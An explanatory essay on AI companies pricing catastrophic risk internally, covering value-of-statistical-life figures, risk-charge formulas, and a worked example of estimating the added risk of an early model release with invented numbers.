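# Internal shadow prices on catastrophic risk in AI companies

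## What an internal price on catastrophic risk is

An internal price on catastrophic risk is an amount of money that a company counts against one of its own decisions because the decision makes a catastrophe more likely. The company calculates the amount itself, without being billed by anyone outside, and considers it alongside the decision's ordinary costs, such as wages and computing power. Economists call this a shadow price. In 2024, 1,753 companies in 56 countries reported an internal price on carbon, according to Patch, BCG and Oxford Net Zero's *Guidelines for setting a net zero-aligned internal carbon price* (2025). The companies that build the most capable AI systems could in principle do the same for the chance that one of those systems helps to kill a large number of people. It is much less clear whether they could do it well, or whether it would change what they build, release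 or delay.

### A release decision and its missing cost

Suppose a developer has finished training a new model. The developer can release it now or spend another month testing the safeguards and fixing any weaknesses.

The finance team can estimate most of the cost of that month's delay, including lost sales, customers who sign with a competitor, and the wages of the people doing the tests. A careful team would also count the likely costs of a hasty release, such as lawsuits, repairs and bad press. But the team has no commercial reason to count the harm to the people who would die if the model helped someone make a biological weapon. Most of them are not customers, employees or shareholders. Courts might make the company pay damages for part of the harm, but a company cannot lose more than it owns, and a large catastrophe would cost far more than that.

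An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people who have no part in it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) applies the term to catastrophic risk from AI. Developers collect the gains from building more powerful models, while the risk falls on society and future generations, and its cost does not enter decisions about release and scaling. The textbook remedy goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that governments could use taxes to make companies count such costs. An internal price would add a similar sum to a company's calculations without government involvement, but nobody could force the company to pay it.

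Ordinary corporate reporting covers risks to investors and leaves out much of the risk to everyone else. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and 93 of the filing's 335 pages were risk factors (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But a risk factor in such a filing is something that could hurt the shareholders' investment. When Anthropic warned that its models might develop faster than its safety measures, the consequences it listed were safety incidents, regulatory intervention, and damage to its reputation and business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s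 risks to investors*, objected that the company had little to tell everybody else. This is accurate, but it is a weak criticism of Anthropic in particular because the disclosure rules ask for risks to investors.

### The risk charge

The standard way to include an uncertain harm in a calculation is to use its expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $5 million is an expected loss of $5,000.

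For the release decision, the total probability of a catastrophe matters less than the difference between the two options. That difference is the risk increment: the change in the probability of a defined catastrophe caused by one decision. Multiplying it by the dollar value of the loss gives the risk charge, which the company enters as a cost of the decision. Where the loss consists of deaths, the formula is

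Risk charge = Δp × N × V

Here Δp is the probability of the catastrophe if the company releases now, minus the probability if it waits a month. N is the number of deaths if the catastrophe happens, and V is the dollar value per death.

The usual candidate for V is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people together give up to prevent one expected death among them. Economists infer it from small changes in individual risk, often from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,420 to bear an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, then on average one of them will die, and together they receive $14.2 million. The VSL is the sum of these payments for small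 risks, and none of the workers agreed to die for that amount.

To apply this to the release decision, suppose, with invented numbers, that the catastrophe would kill a million people. The developer's analysts put its probability at 3 in 100,000 if the company releases now and 2 in 100,000 if it waits a month, so releasing now adds a risk of 1 in 100,000. That is 10 expected deaths, and at $14.2 million each, the risk charge is $142 million. If the delay would cost the company $100 million, it should wait. If the analysts had estimated half the added risk, the charge would have been $71 million and the company should have released. A difference of 5 in a million, in a probability that nobody has ever observed, can therefore change the decision.

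The charge applies when the company makes a decision, whether or not a catastrophe follows. A safety project that lowers the probability of catastrophe earns a negative charge, or credit, and the company could then use the formula to rank such projects by cost. Deaths are only part of the harm in most disasters, so a fuller version would replace N × V with a total that includes injuries and destroyed property. A company that had already budgeted for lawsuits over the same deaths would need to subtract that amount to avoid counting some of the harm twice.

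The same multiplication can be applied to a whole population. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research article, starts from a value of about $10 million per life and finds that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US economic output per person. Few people could pay that much, which suggests some caution about applying a value inferred from small risks to large ones.

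### Two meanings of "shadow price"

The phrase "shadow price" has two meanings, and they can give very different numbers for the same risk.

The older technical meaning comes from optimisation, where a shadow price is the value of relaxing a constraint by one unit. A developer might, for example, cap the probability of the catastrophe at some level L and earn as much as it can within that limit. If raising L by 1 in 10,000 would let the company earn another $50 million, the limit's shadow price is $50 million per 1-in-10,000 of probability. This figure depends on what the company could sell, not on how many people might die.

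A risk charge uses the second meaning, which comes from accounting. The IFRS Foundation, which issues international reporting standards, defines a shadow price for carbon as a theoretical cost that a company does not charge but can use to understand trade-offs, such as when it compares investments. Such a price for catastrophic risk would start from the harm to outsiders. For the event that kills a million people, each 1-in-10,000 increase in probability adds 100 expected deaths, valued at $1.42 billion.

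A little calculus shows how the two fit together. Let x stand for how early the company releases, π(x) for its profit and p(x) for the probability of catastrophe, both of which rise with x. A company that maximises profit under the limit will, where the limit binds, release at the point where

π′(x) = λ p′(x)

and λ is the shadow price of the limit. A company with no limit that instead subtracts a charge of c for each unit of probability, where c = N × V, will release at the point where

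π′(x) = c p′(x)

If λ equals c and the curves are reasonably well-behaved, the two companies make the same choice. In the example, λ and c are far apart. Tightening the limit by one small step would cost the company about $50 million and avert $1.42 billion of expected harm, so the company would tighten the limit if it believed its own price.

The nearest public relative of a price on catastrophic risk shows how easily the two meanings get mixed up. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021) is a forum post from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct charitable money to where it does the most good. The post's question was how much the movement's funders should pay to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Its author was comfortable with about $100 million, leaned towards $300 million for urgent grants, and leaned weakly against $1 billion. These numbers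 came partly from guesses about how much money the movement had and what that money could buy, which makes them close to the value of a constraint. (The author later called them off-the-cuff and not robust.)

Using the VSL gives a much higher figure. A 0.01% chance of killing eight billion people is 800,000 expected deaths, or about $11.4 trillion, which is more than 100,000 times the post's $100 million. Applying an American VSL to everyone on Earth is open to dispute, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap. The two figures don't need to match, because the smaller is roughly what a limited charitable budget should pay for a reduction in risk, while the larger is an estimate of what the loss is worth. A developer that used the charitable figure to price its own releases would greatly undercharge itself for the risk.

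A company can also infer a price from its past decisions. Patch, BCG and Oxford Net Zero describe an implicit carbon price, which a company calculates from what it has already spent on cutting emissions. Similarly, a developer that gave up $100 million of sales to lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 has an implicit price on that risk, even if nobody there has calculated it.

An internal fee differs from all of these because part of the company actually pays it. In IFRS's definition, the company charges the fee to a business activity, product line or other unit, much as one division bills another. With a shadow price, the $142 million in the release example appears in a memo to the executives and no budget changes. With an internal fee, the division that wants to release early pays $142 million out of its own budget, perhaps to the team that tests safeguards. The company as a whole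 is no poorer and the people at risk receive nothing, but the head of the division has less to spend. *Integrating climate with financials*, by Kwan, Amorim and colleagues, describes a similar scheme for carbon at Microsoft, in which business units pay for their emissions and can watch the fee grow during the year. The proceeds fund renewable energy and efficiency projects. The paper also reports a common complaint that managers see shadow prices as "not real money".

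### Which catastrophe the price covers

"Catastrophe" covers events of vastly different severity. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI models, sets its definition near the low end. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escape from the control of its developer or user.

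Other definitions require far more harm. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* uses "catastrophic" only for the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counts a remaining population below 5,000 as extinction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia.

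How a company defines "a catastrophe" affects the size of the risk charge more than anything else in the formula, and the company can't price a change in probability until it has specified the event. For a decision that adds one in a million to the probability of a catastrophe, the charge is $724 if the event is 51 deaths, just over California's threshold, and about $114 billion if it is the death of all eight billion people.

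A broad label such as "more than 50 deaths" is not specific enough either, because it includes both of those events. A company would have to divide the range into bands that do not overlap, estimate an increment and an average death toll for each band, and add up the charges. It would need to specify a time period, since a disaster is less likely within a year than within a decade. It would also have to decide how to treat harms other than deaths, because a formula that counts only deaths would assign a charge of zero to a permanent dystopia in which nobody died early.

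California's statute also excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, and from lawful activity of the federal government. Both exclusions may make sense in a law about developers' duties, but a company that copied them into its internal price would charge itself nothing for a lawful federal use of its model that killed thousands of people.

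### Whether any AI developer has such a price

No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it counts added catastrophic risk as a dollar cost when making decisions. One might do so privately, since a shadow price moves no money and would not appear in published accounts. Developers do publish other information about how they manage risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, provides for risk reports and outside review of them. California requires large developers to publish how they set capability thresholds and apply safeguards, but does not require them to put a dollar value on the harm.

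A developer that wanted a working price would need a value for the loss, an estimate of the change in probability, and a decision that the result could change. The value is contestable, but governments publish figures to start from. The probability is harder to estimate. Faivre and Cen call the capability, probability and expected harm involved in frontier risks "inherently speculative". The decision may also be settled already. If the chief executive has promised customers a launch date, a memo with a $142 million charge in it will probably not change that date.

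## Putting a dollar value on deaths and catastrophes

The risk charge values each death at $14.2 million, a figure that comes from studies of what Americans earn in dangerous jobs. Those studies did not look at decisions that risk the lives of a whole country. A company that wants to use the figure for a catastrophe needs to know how economists arrived at it and when it no longer makes sense to use it.

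### Where the official figure comes from

If two jobs are otherwise alike, most people want more money for the one that is more likely to kill them. Economists estimate how much more by comparing pay and death rates across many industries and occupations, controlling for factors such as education, location and union membership. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, puts the average American worker's risk of dying on the job at about 1 in 25,000 a year, and the extra pay for bearing it at about $360. Dividing $360 by 1/25,000 gives $9 million per expected death.

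This extra pay rarely appears on a payslip, though elephant handlers at the Philadelphia Zoo did get a premium of $1,000 a year because elephants are the greatest danger to zookeepers. Researchers usually have to infer it, and their estimates will be wrong if dangerous jobs are also unpleasant in ways that the data miss, or if workers misjudge the danger. Better data have helped with some of these problems. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts every fatal injury at work instead of relying on a sample, and some studies follow the same people from job to job, so that differences between cautious and reckless workers matter less. In one of these studies, cited by Viscusi, workers who moved into riskier jobs and workers who moved into safer ones had similar VSLs. This suggests that the VSLs used for government safety rules, which mostly reduce risk, could also be used to price a release,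 which adds risk.

The main alternative is to survey people about what they would pay to reduce a risk. Surveys can cover any risk, including those that no labour market covers, but the answers are hypothetical and often fail a basic consistency test. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death should pay about $2,000 to remove a chance twice as large. *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (Trottenberg and Rivkin, 2013), the US Department of Transportation's main statement of its method, notes that surveys have not reliably found this. A smaller group of studies looks at purchases and at habits such as wearing a seat belt, though for seat belts the researcher has to guess how much drivers value the few seconds it takes to buckle up.

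Before VSLs came into use, government analysts valued a death at roughly the victim's lost earnings, which gave much lower numbers. In 1982 the US workplace safety regulator used lost earnings and medical bills to assess a rule on warning workers about hazards. The costs exceeded the benefits, and the White House budget office rejected the rule. The government asked Viscusi to settle the dispute, and he replaced the regulator's figure with a VSL of $3 million, about ten times as much. The benefits then exceeded the costs, and the Reagan administration approved the rule.

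The Department of Transportation's current figure goes back to its review for 2012. Trottenberg and Rivkin list 15 wage studies that used the full count of workplace deaths. They kept nine, with estimates from about $7.2 million to $12.8 million, and took the average, $9.1 million. Two of the six they dropped had estimates of about $22 million and $36 million, which they considered implausibly high. Keeping those two would have raised the average to about $12.7 million. Dropping them was probably sensible, but it shows how much the official figure depends on the reviewers' judgement about which studies to include.

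Since then the figure has risen by 56%, to $14.2 million for 2025. The US Department of Transportation attributes the whole rise to inflation and growth in real incomes. Its method assumes that when real incomes grow by 1%, people will pay 1% more for the same reduction in risk. So the increase isn't evidence that Americans have become more cautious. The underlying studies still use data from 1997 to 2003, according to *The Value of Statistical Life* (Banzhaf, 2022).

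### How uncertain the figure is

Other US agencies have used similar values. In 2019 dollars, Banzhaf gives $10.9 million for the Department of Transportation, $10.8 million for the Department of Health and Human Services, and $11.2 million for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). But in 2026 the EPA decided to stop putting dollar values on some health benefits. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) criticise this decision at length in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*.

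The research is less settled than this agreement suggests. Hundreds of studies have estimated the VSL. Several meta-analyses have each combined many studies into one estimate, and those estimates range from $4.3 million to $13.8 million. Banzhaf combined the meta-analyses and got a central value of $8.0 million, with a 90% interval from $2.4 million to $14.0 million. The department's $10.9 million is inside that interval but well above the central value.

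A more serious worry is that journals may prefer to publish large positive estimates. A study that finds workers get no extra pay for danger, or get less, looks like a failure and may go unpublished. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, calculated that correcting for this would cut the average VSL from wage studies by 70–80%. For surveys, *Publication Selection Biases in Stated Preference Estimates* attributes about 90% of the average published value to the same bias. However, *The Role of Publication Selection Bias in Estimates* finds no statistically significant bias in wage studies that use the full count of workplace deaths, the kind behind the department's figure. This result is more relevant to the US number because the data are better, but a company would still be unwise to treat $14.2 million as precise. It could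 check whether each decision changes at around $2.5 million per death.

### Why courts award less

A company might prefer to value a death at what a court would make it pay. *Dollars and Death* (Posner and Sunstein, 2004) compares court awards with the values federal agencies used for a death. In a sample of wrongful-death cases from 2001, the median award was $961,000, and a few very large awards pulled the mean up to $3.8 million. The median agency value at about that time was $5.9 million, about six times the median award.

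The gap arises because courts and agencies measure different losses. In most US states, courts compensate the survivors, mainly for lost income, and award nothing for what the dead person lost by dying. The VSL that agencies use covers the victim's own loss but not the survivors'. In principle, the death of a retired person with no dependants might cost the company responsible little more than the funeral, though in practice juries often find ways to award more.

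The agencies' approach is better for decisions made in advance, because those decisions set how much risk to impose, and the people who might die have the most at stake. Posner and Sunstein argue that courts should count the victim's own loss too, and estimate that their reforms would at least double average damages. The legal scholar Robert Cooter similarly concludes that damages based on the precautions a reasonable person takes would be several times the US average in fatal car accidents. A company that forecasts its lawsuits and uses the court figure, as Ford once did, will set its internal charge for risk too low.

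### From one death to 340 million

Suppose a decision adds one in a million to the probability of an event that kills all 340 million Americans. That is 340 expected deaths, so at $14.2 million each the risk charge is about $4.8 billion. The charge would be about $800 million using the low end of Banzhaf's interval and about $330 million using the median court award.

A value estimated from the wages of miners and roofers can be applied to a risk of everyone in a country dying, because the risk to each person is no larger than the risks in the wage studies. Each American bears an additional one-in-a-million chance of death, and $4.8 billion is the sum of 340 million payments of $14.20, an amount most people could easily afford.

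The method fails at much larger risks, such as a 1% chance of death, which few people could afford to pay to avoid. Trottenberg and Rivkin warn that a constant VSL stops being appropriate once the payment is a substantial part of someone's annual income. A company can therefore use the VSL with some confidence to value the tiny risk added by a single decision, but it can't value the total risk from the AI industry the same way if that risk is anywhere near 1%.

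This approach also assumes that 340 million deaths at once are exactly 340 million times as bad as one. Arguably they are worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild or to remember the dead. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025) raises the opposite possibility, that the public regards extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. The wage data can't settle this, because they reflect risks to individual workers whose deaths leave the rest of society intact. Adding up the individual losses is a reasonable starting point mainly because it includes only harms that almost everyone accepts as harms.

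Richard Posner, a federal judge and the father of Sunstein's co-author, did a similar calculation in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He considered a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, whose collisions a few people had worried might produce an exotic form of matter that would consume the Earth. Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, which he regarded as conservative, and assumed the accelerator had a 1-in-10-million chance of causing it each year. The expected loss was then $60 million a year, a cost that a large physics project could plausibly bear.

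The $600 trillion is roughly $100,000 for each person then alive. With today's population of about eight billion and the American VSL of $14.2 million, the same probability would give an expected loss of about $11 billion a year, and no accelerator would be worth running at that cost. The probability is usually the more doubtful number in these calculations, but when analysts disagree about the value per death by a factor of 100, that value can also determine whether the risk is worth taking.

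### How much society should spend on the risk

The most developed attempt to apply the VSL to AI is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones. Jones asks what share of national income people should spend on making advanced AI safer, and sets aside whether anyone should build it.

In the model, a typical person has income y and divides it between consumption c and spending on safety x. At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, a catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as safety spending rises. If the person survives, the rest of life is worth V. The person chooses x to maximise

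u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c, and β makes the future count slightly less than the present. The best choice satisfies the first-order condition

u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V

The left side is what the person loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the small fall in the chance of death which that dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the person's remaining life. If the right side is larger, the person should spend more on safety.

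Jones rearranges the condition so that s/(1 − s), where s is the share of income spent on safety, equals the product of three things: the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, the size of the risk, and the value of remaining life as a multiple of a year's consumption. A VSL of $10 million is about 180 times annual US consumption per person. If the risk is 1% and each 1% rise in spending reduces it by only 0.01%, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. It would therefore be worth spending about 1.8% of national income on safety even if the spending did very little to reduce risk.

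At baseline, the full model also assumes that the risk of extinction is 1% without any safety spending and that money can remove at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's national income would remove half of the removable risk. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

This result is less sensitive to the VSL than one might expect. Halving the value of life to $5 million reduces optimal spending to 8.3%, and so does halving the initial risk. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk, optimal spending would be 5.9%. To allow for uncertainty in all the inputs at once, Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing values from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of national income and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs.

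In nearly all of the other third, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, so even the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1%, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged, reduces optimal spending to zero. The average of 8.1% therefore depends heavily on letting the risk range from 0% to 2%. Someone who accepts the model's equations but thinks the risk is 1 in 10,000 can conclude that society should spend nothing.

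In the model, the price of a death also falls as people pay more to avoid it. Under the baseline assumptions, avoiding each expected death is worth $10 million to people at the start and a little under $5 million once they are giving up 15.8% of their income. Part of the fall comes from discounting and from the victims being ten years older when the catastrophe arrives. The rest comes from people being poorer, so each remaining dollar matters more to them. The Department of Transportation warned about this problem with large risks, which a model like this can account for, unlike simple multiplication.

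Benefits should be valued in the same way as harms. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) considers a one-off gamble in which AI either raises economic growth to 10% a year or kills everyone. People who value a given percentage rise in income equally, however rich they are, would accept a 33% chance of death. People for whom the value of extra consumption falls faster as they get richer, which is probably more realistic, would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates from disease, even this second group would accept around 25%, because to them a death from cancer is as bad as a death from AI.

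A company's risk charge should therefore count lives saved outside the company at the same VSL as lives lost. But the credit must cover only the lives saved by the decision being evaluated. If releasing a model a month early brings a cure forward by a month, the company can claim only the lives saved in that month, not everyone the cure will ever save.

### Ordinary cost-benefit tests and the asteroid objection

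Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments do not need a special theory to justify spending to prevent catastrophes. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume the package would lower the probability of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

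They then choose cautious values for everything else. A VSL of $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, gives $1.27 trillion in benefits. Discounting this at 7% a year, as if every benefit arrived at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. With the assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

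The weak point of the argument is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which is less well supported than the valuation. Shulman and Thornley present the estimate as a judgement, and defend it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand versions of the world and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package would break even at about 0.06 percentage points, which leaves limited room for error.

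Chevalier doubts that society values these deaths as highly as the VSL implies, and cites spending on asteroid defence as evidence. Like an AI catastrophe, a large asteroid could kill everyone, and the country that pays to deflect it can't keep the benefit to itself. Chevalier estimates that US programmes have halved a risk of about 2.4 in a million a year. Over ten years, that cuts the probability of losing the US population by 1.2 in 100,000, which prevents about 4,000 expected deaths. The programmes cost about $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a person ten years from now.

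The estimate is rough, and it understates the implied value because it includes smaller asteroids that would destroy a city but treats a hit on the United States as if it killed the whole population. Counting only the asteroids that could end civilisation raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, which is still very low.

A bigger problem with reading the asteroid figure as the price Americans put on their lives is that spending can be low because protection is cheap. Someone who buys a $20 smoke alarm might have paid much more for it, so the price doesn't show how much they value their life. The asteroid figure implies a low value only if the government could have bought more protection at the same rate and chose not to. Chevalier assumes that it could, but acknowledges that returns may diminish. Chevalier also notes that a government might spend too little even if its citizens cared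 a great deal, because voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge and each country can leave others to pay. In a 2023 poll that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

The asteroid evidence is a better guide to what governments will do than to what a catastrophe would cost. A developer should not lower its price per death because Congress has underfunded planetary defence, but it should expect little public pressure to adopt a high one.

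### Fat tails and several catastrophes at once

The worst disasters can account for most of the expected loss when their probability falls more slowly than their death toll rises. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people, a 1-in-a-million chance of one that kills a million, and a 1-in-100-million chance of one that kills a billion. The expected deaths are 0.1, 1 and 10, so about 90% of the risk charge comes from the event the company knows least about. Statisticians call a distribution like this fat-tailed.

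In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that when people have only limited data about the worst outcomes, the probability of larger losses can shrink so slowly that the expected loss has no upper bound. Society would then be willing to give up almost everything to reduce the risk slightly. The result depends on assuming that losses in welfare grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected to this assumption. The wage studies give some reason to agree with him, because people accept small chances of death for a few hundred dollars a year, which they would not do if death were infinitely bad.

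Weitzman's own solution was to cap the loss, but the answer then depends on where the analyst sets the cap. A risk charge based on deaths has a natural cap and can't be infinite, because a catastrophe can't kill more than the eight billion people alive. The charge can still depend mostly on a probability that is little more than a guess. A company should report how much of its charge comes from each size of disaster so that executives can see when this is happening.

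*Averting Catastrophes* (2015), by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, identifies a different problem. Economists normally assess each project separately and approve the ones whose benefits exceed their costs. This can give the wrong answer when the projects are large enough to change how rich everybody is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that society faces two catastrophes. It would give up 50% of its consumption for good to avert either one alone, and averting each would cost 40%. Each project passes when considered separately. But a society that has paid for the first has only 60% of its consumption left, and another cut of 40% would hurt much more. Martin and Pindyck's rule is to choose the set of projects that maximises

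(1 + sum of the benefits B) ÷ (product of the terms 1 + K)

Under the attitude to risk that Jones assumes, 1 + B is 1/(1 − w) and 1 + K is 1/(1 − τ), where w is the share of consumption society would give up to avert a catastrophe and τ is the share it would have to pay. Doing nothing scores 1. Averting one catastrophe scores 2 ÷ 1.67, or 1.2, and averting both scores 3 ÷ 2.78, or 1.08, so society should avert only one.

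Competition between risks matters a lot for a government planning to spend 15.8% of national income on AI safety, because preventing pandemics and nuclear war would draw on the same money. It hardly matters for a single model release, because a charge equivalent to $14.20 per American leaves everyone about as rich as before. A company can therefore add up the charges for separate small decisions without adjusting each one for the others.

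### Future generations and poorer countries

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Whether that is a loss, and how large, is a moral question that can't be settled by wage studies. Jones finds that counting one future generation the size of the present one, with lives valued twice as highly because a newborn has more years ahead than a 40-year-old, raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of national income.

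One generation is a modest addition compared with the trillions of future people some philosophers consider. If a company counted one trillion of them at $14.2 million each, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would carry a charge of $14.2 trillion, and the company could never release anything it suspected of adding even a tiny risk. Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to concern for the far future, similarly argue that if governments gave overwhelming weight to future people, they would impose sacrifices on the living that voters would never accept. They recommend that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they argue would reduce risk almost as much.

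A company has even less standing than a government to decide what unborn people are worth, so it would do better to base its internal price on the deaths of people alive today and to state that the price excludes future generations. If its leaders believe that extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves, a fixed limit on the probability of extinction would express that belief more honestly than an enormous invented price.

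Valuing lives in poorer countries is a more immediate problem, because the people there are alive now and would bear the risk. VSLs rise with income because they depend on what people can afford to pay. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives $8.5 million for the United States and a global average of $2.7 million. The average for low- and middle-income countries is about $1 million, according to the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*. The evidence for even these figures is limited. In *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019) found only 26 studies covering 172 countries, several with serious flaws.

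For a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone on Earth, using the global average would cut the charge from $114 billion to about $22 billion.

The OECD recommends scaling the value of a life to each country's income by default. There is a good argument for this when people pay for their own safety, because a poor country that spent as if each life were worth $14.2 million would have too little left for food or schools. The argument is much weaker for an AI developer, which would be paying for other people's safety. Using lower values in poorer countries would also give the developer a reason to try out its riskiest products there.

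The OECD accepts that a single value may suit policies that affect many countries, such as those on air pollution or climate change. The Department of Transportation already applies one figure to rich and poor alike within the United States. A developer whose models could kill people anywhere should do the same across borders. It is harder to say whether the common value should be the American figure or the global average, but using the global average for everyone would at least treat a death in Lagos and a death in San Francisco as equally bad.

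### The objection that nobody agreed

One objection to using the value of a statistical life (VSL) here is that it measures the pay people accept for a risk they choose, as when a roofer takes a dangerous job for extra money. On this view, it is wrong to apply the VSL to deaths from an AI catastrophe, because the people who would die did not agree to the risk and the company does not pay them for it.

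Part of this objection is about whether the number is right. People who accept dangerous jobs tend to mind danger less than other people do. Viscusi reports VSLs far below $9 million for workers in high-risk jobs and $20 million or more for some workers in safer ones. The public also includes people who would never take a dangerous job. Posner and Sunstein recount that when the EPA proposed limits on arsenic in drinking water in 2000, it listed this difference and a possible premium for involuntary risk as reasons its figure might be too low. It made no firm adjustment because economists had not agreed on how to make one. A company that took this seriously could use a higher V. A figure of $20 million would raise the charge from $4.8 billion to $6.8 billion.

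Setting a higher price does not address the deeper objection, which is that the people put at risk have not given permission. If someone damages a neighbour's house, the neighbour has a grievance however carefully that person calculated that their own benefit would exceed the damage.

The usual reply is that everyone imposes small risks on strangers without asking. Drivers do it on every trip, and a society that required each pedestrian's consent would have no cars. Governments also apply VSLs to pollution, which the people breathing it did not choose. Refusing to put a price on the risk protects no one, because the company then makes its decision with the risk counted as zero.

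## Estimating how much risk one decision adds

A company can take the value per death from a government document, but it has to estimate for itself how much risk a decision adds. No one has yet killed a million people with help from an AI model, so there are no past cases to count. The usual approach is to break the catastrophe into steps, some of which are common enough to study, and estimate each step separately.

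### A worked chain

The developer in the first section can release a model now or spend another month improving its safeguards. The analysts first define the event as an attack in the year after release in which a group uses a biological weapon and kills about a million people. The definition includes attacks made without the model's help, because some of the groups that the model refuses to help will carry on without it, and the company wants to know how the total probability changes.

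The analysts then list the steps that lead to the event and estimate each one under both options. All of these numbers are invented.

| Step | Release now | Wait a month |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of groups that seriously try, per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a group gets useful help past the safeguards | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that a group with help builds a working weapon | 2.1% | 2.1% |
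| Chance that a group without help builds one | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a working weapon kills about a million people | 1% | 1% |
| Probability of the catastrophe | 3 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |

If the company releases now, a quarter of the groups get help, so an average group has a 0.6% chance of building a weapon. Multiplying that by 0.5 groups and by 1% gives 3 in 100,000. If the company waits a month, the average group's chance falls to 0.4%, and the same calculation gives 2 in 100,000. The difference is the 1 in 100,000 that produced a risk charge of $142 million.

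The subtraction can also be written as a single formula:

Δp = n × (b₁ − b₂) × (w₁ − w₀) × d

Here n is the number of groups, b₁ and b₂ are the chances of getting past the safeguards now and after a month, w₁ and w₀ are the chances of building a weapon with and without help, and d is the chance that the weapon kills a million people.

Two of the four factors are differences, which affects what evidence the company needs. A model that gives excellent advice on weapons adds little risk if the group could have done nearly as well with textbooks. Anthropic calls this difference "uplift" and, in a report on misuse of its models, defines it as how much more harm people caused with AI than without it (Anthropic, 2026). Similarly, if the extra month of work would not stop any more groups from getting help, the risk increment is zero, however dangerous the model is.

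The company can gather evidence on some of these factors much more easily than on others. It can pay testers to attack the safeguards, and it can run trials in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model. It knows much less about how many groups would try to build a weapon, and it has almost no evidence about the chance that a homemade weapon would kill a million people rather than three.

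For a full estimate, analysts would repeat the exercise for other chains of events, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or a model escaping its developer's control, and add up the results. Leaving out a chain amounts to assuming that it adds no risk.

### How the errors multiply

Suppose the analysts' estimate of each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low. If all four are too low, the true increment is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, times their estimate. If all four are too high, it is 1/81 of their estimate. The risk charge could then be anything from under $2 million to about $11.5 billion.

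That is the worst case, because independent errors partly cancel. If each range is a 90% interval and the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90% interval is a factor of nine either way. The charge then runs from about $16 million to about $1.3 billion. The $100 million cost of the delay is well inside that range.

The analysts should also report the average of the possible values in the range, because a risk charge is an expected loss. In this example the middle value is $142 million but the average is about $350 million, because a true value nine times higher than the middle would add far more harm than one nine times lower would remove. A team that multiplies its best guesses for each factor will therefore tend to charge too little. However, the average depends heavily on how likely the highest values are, which the analysts are mostly guessing.

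Assuming that the factors are independent is often too generous. If the same people estimate every factor and are too optimistic about the model, they will probably be too optimistic about several factors at once.

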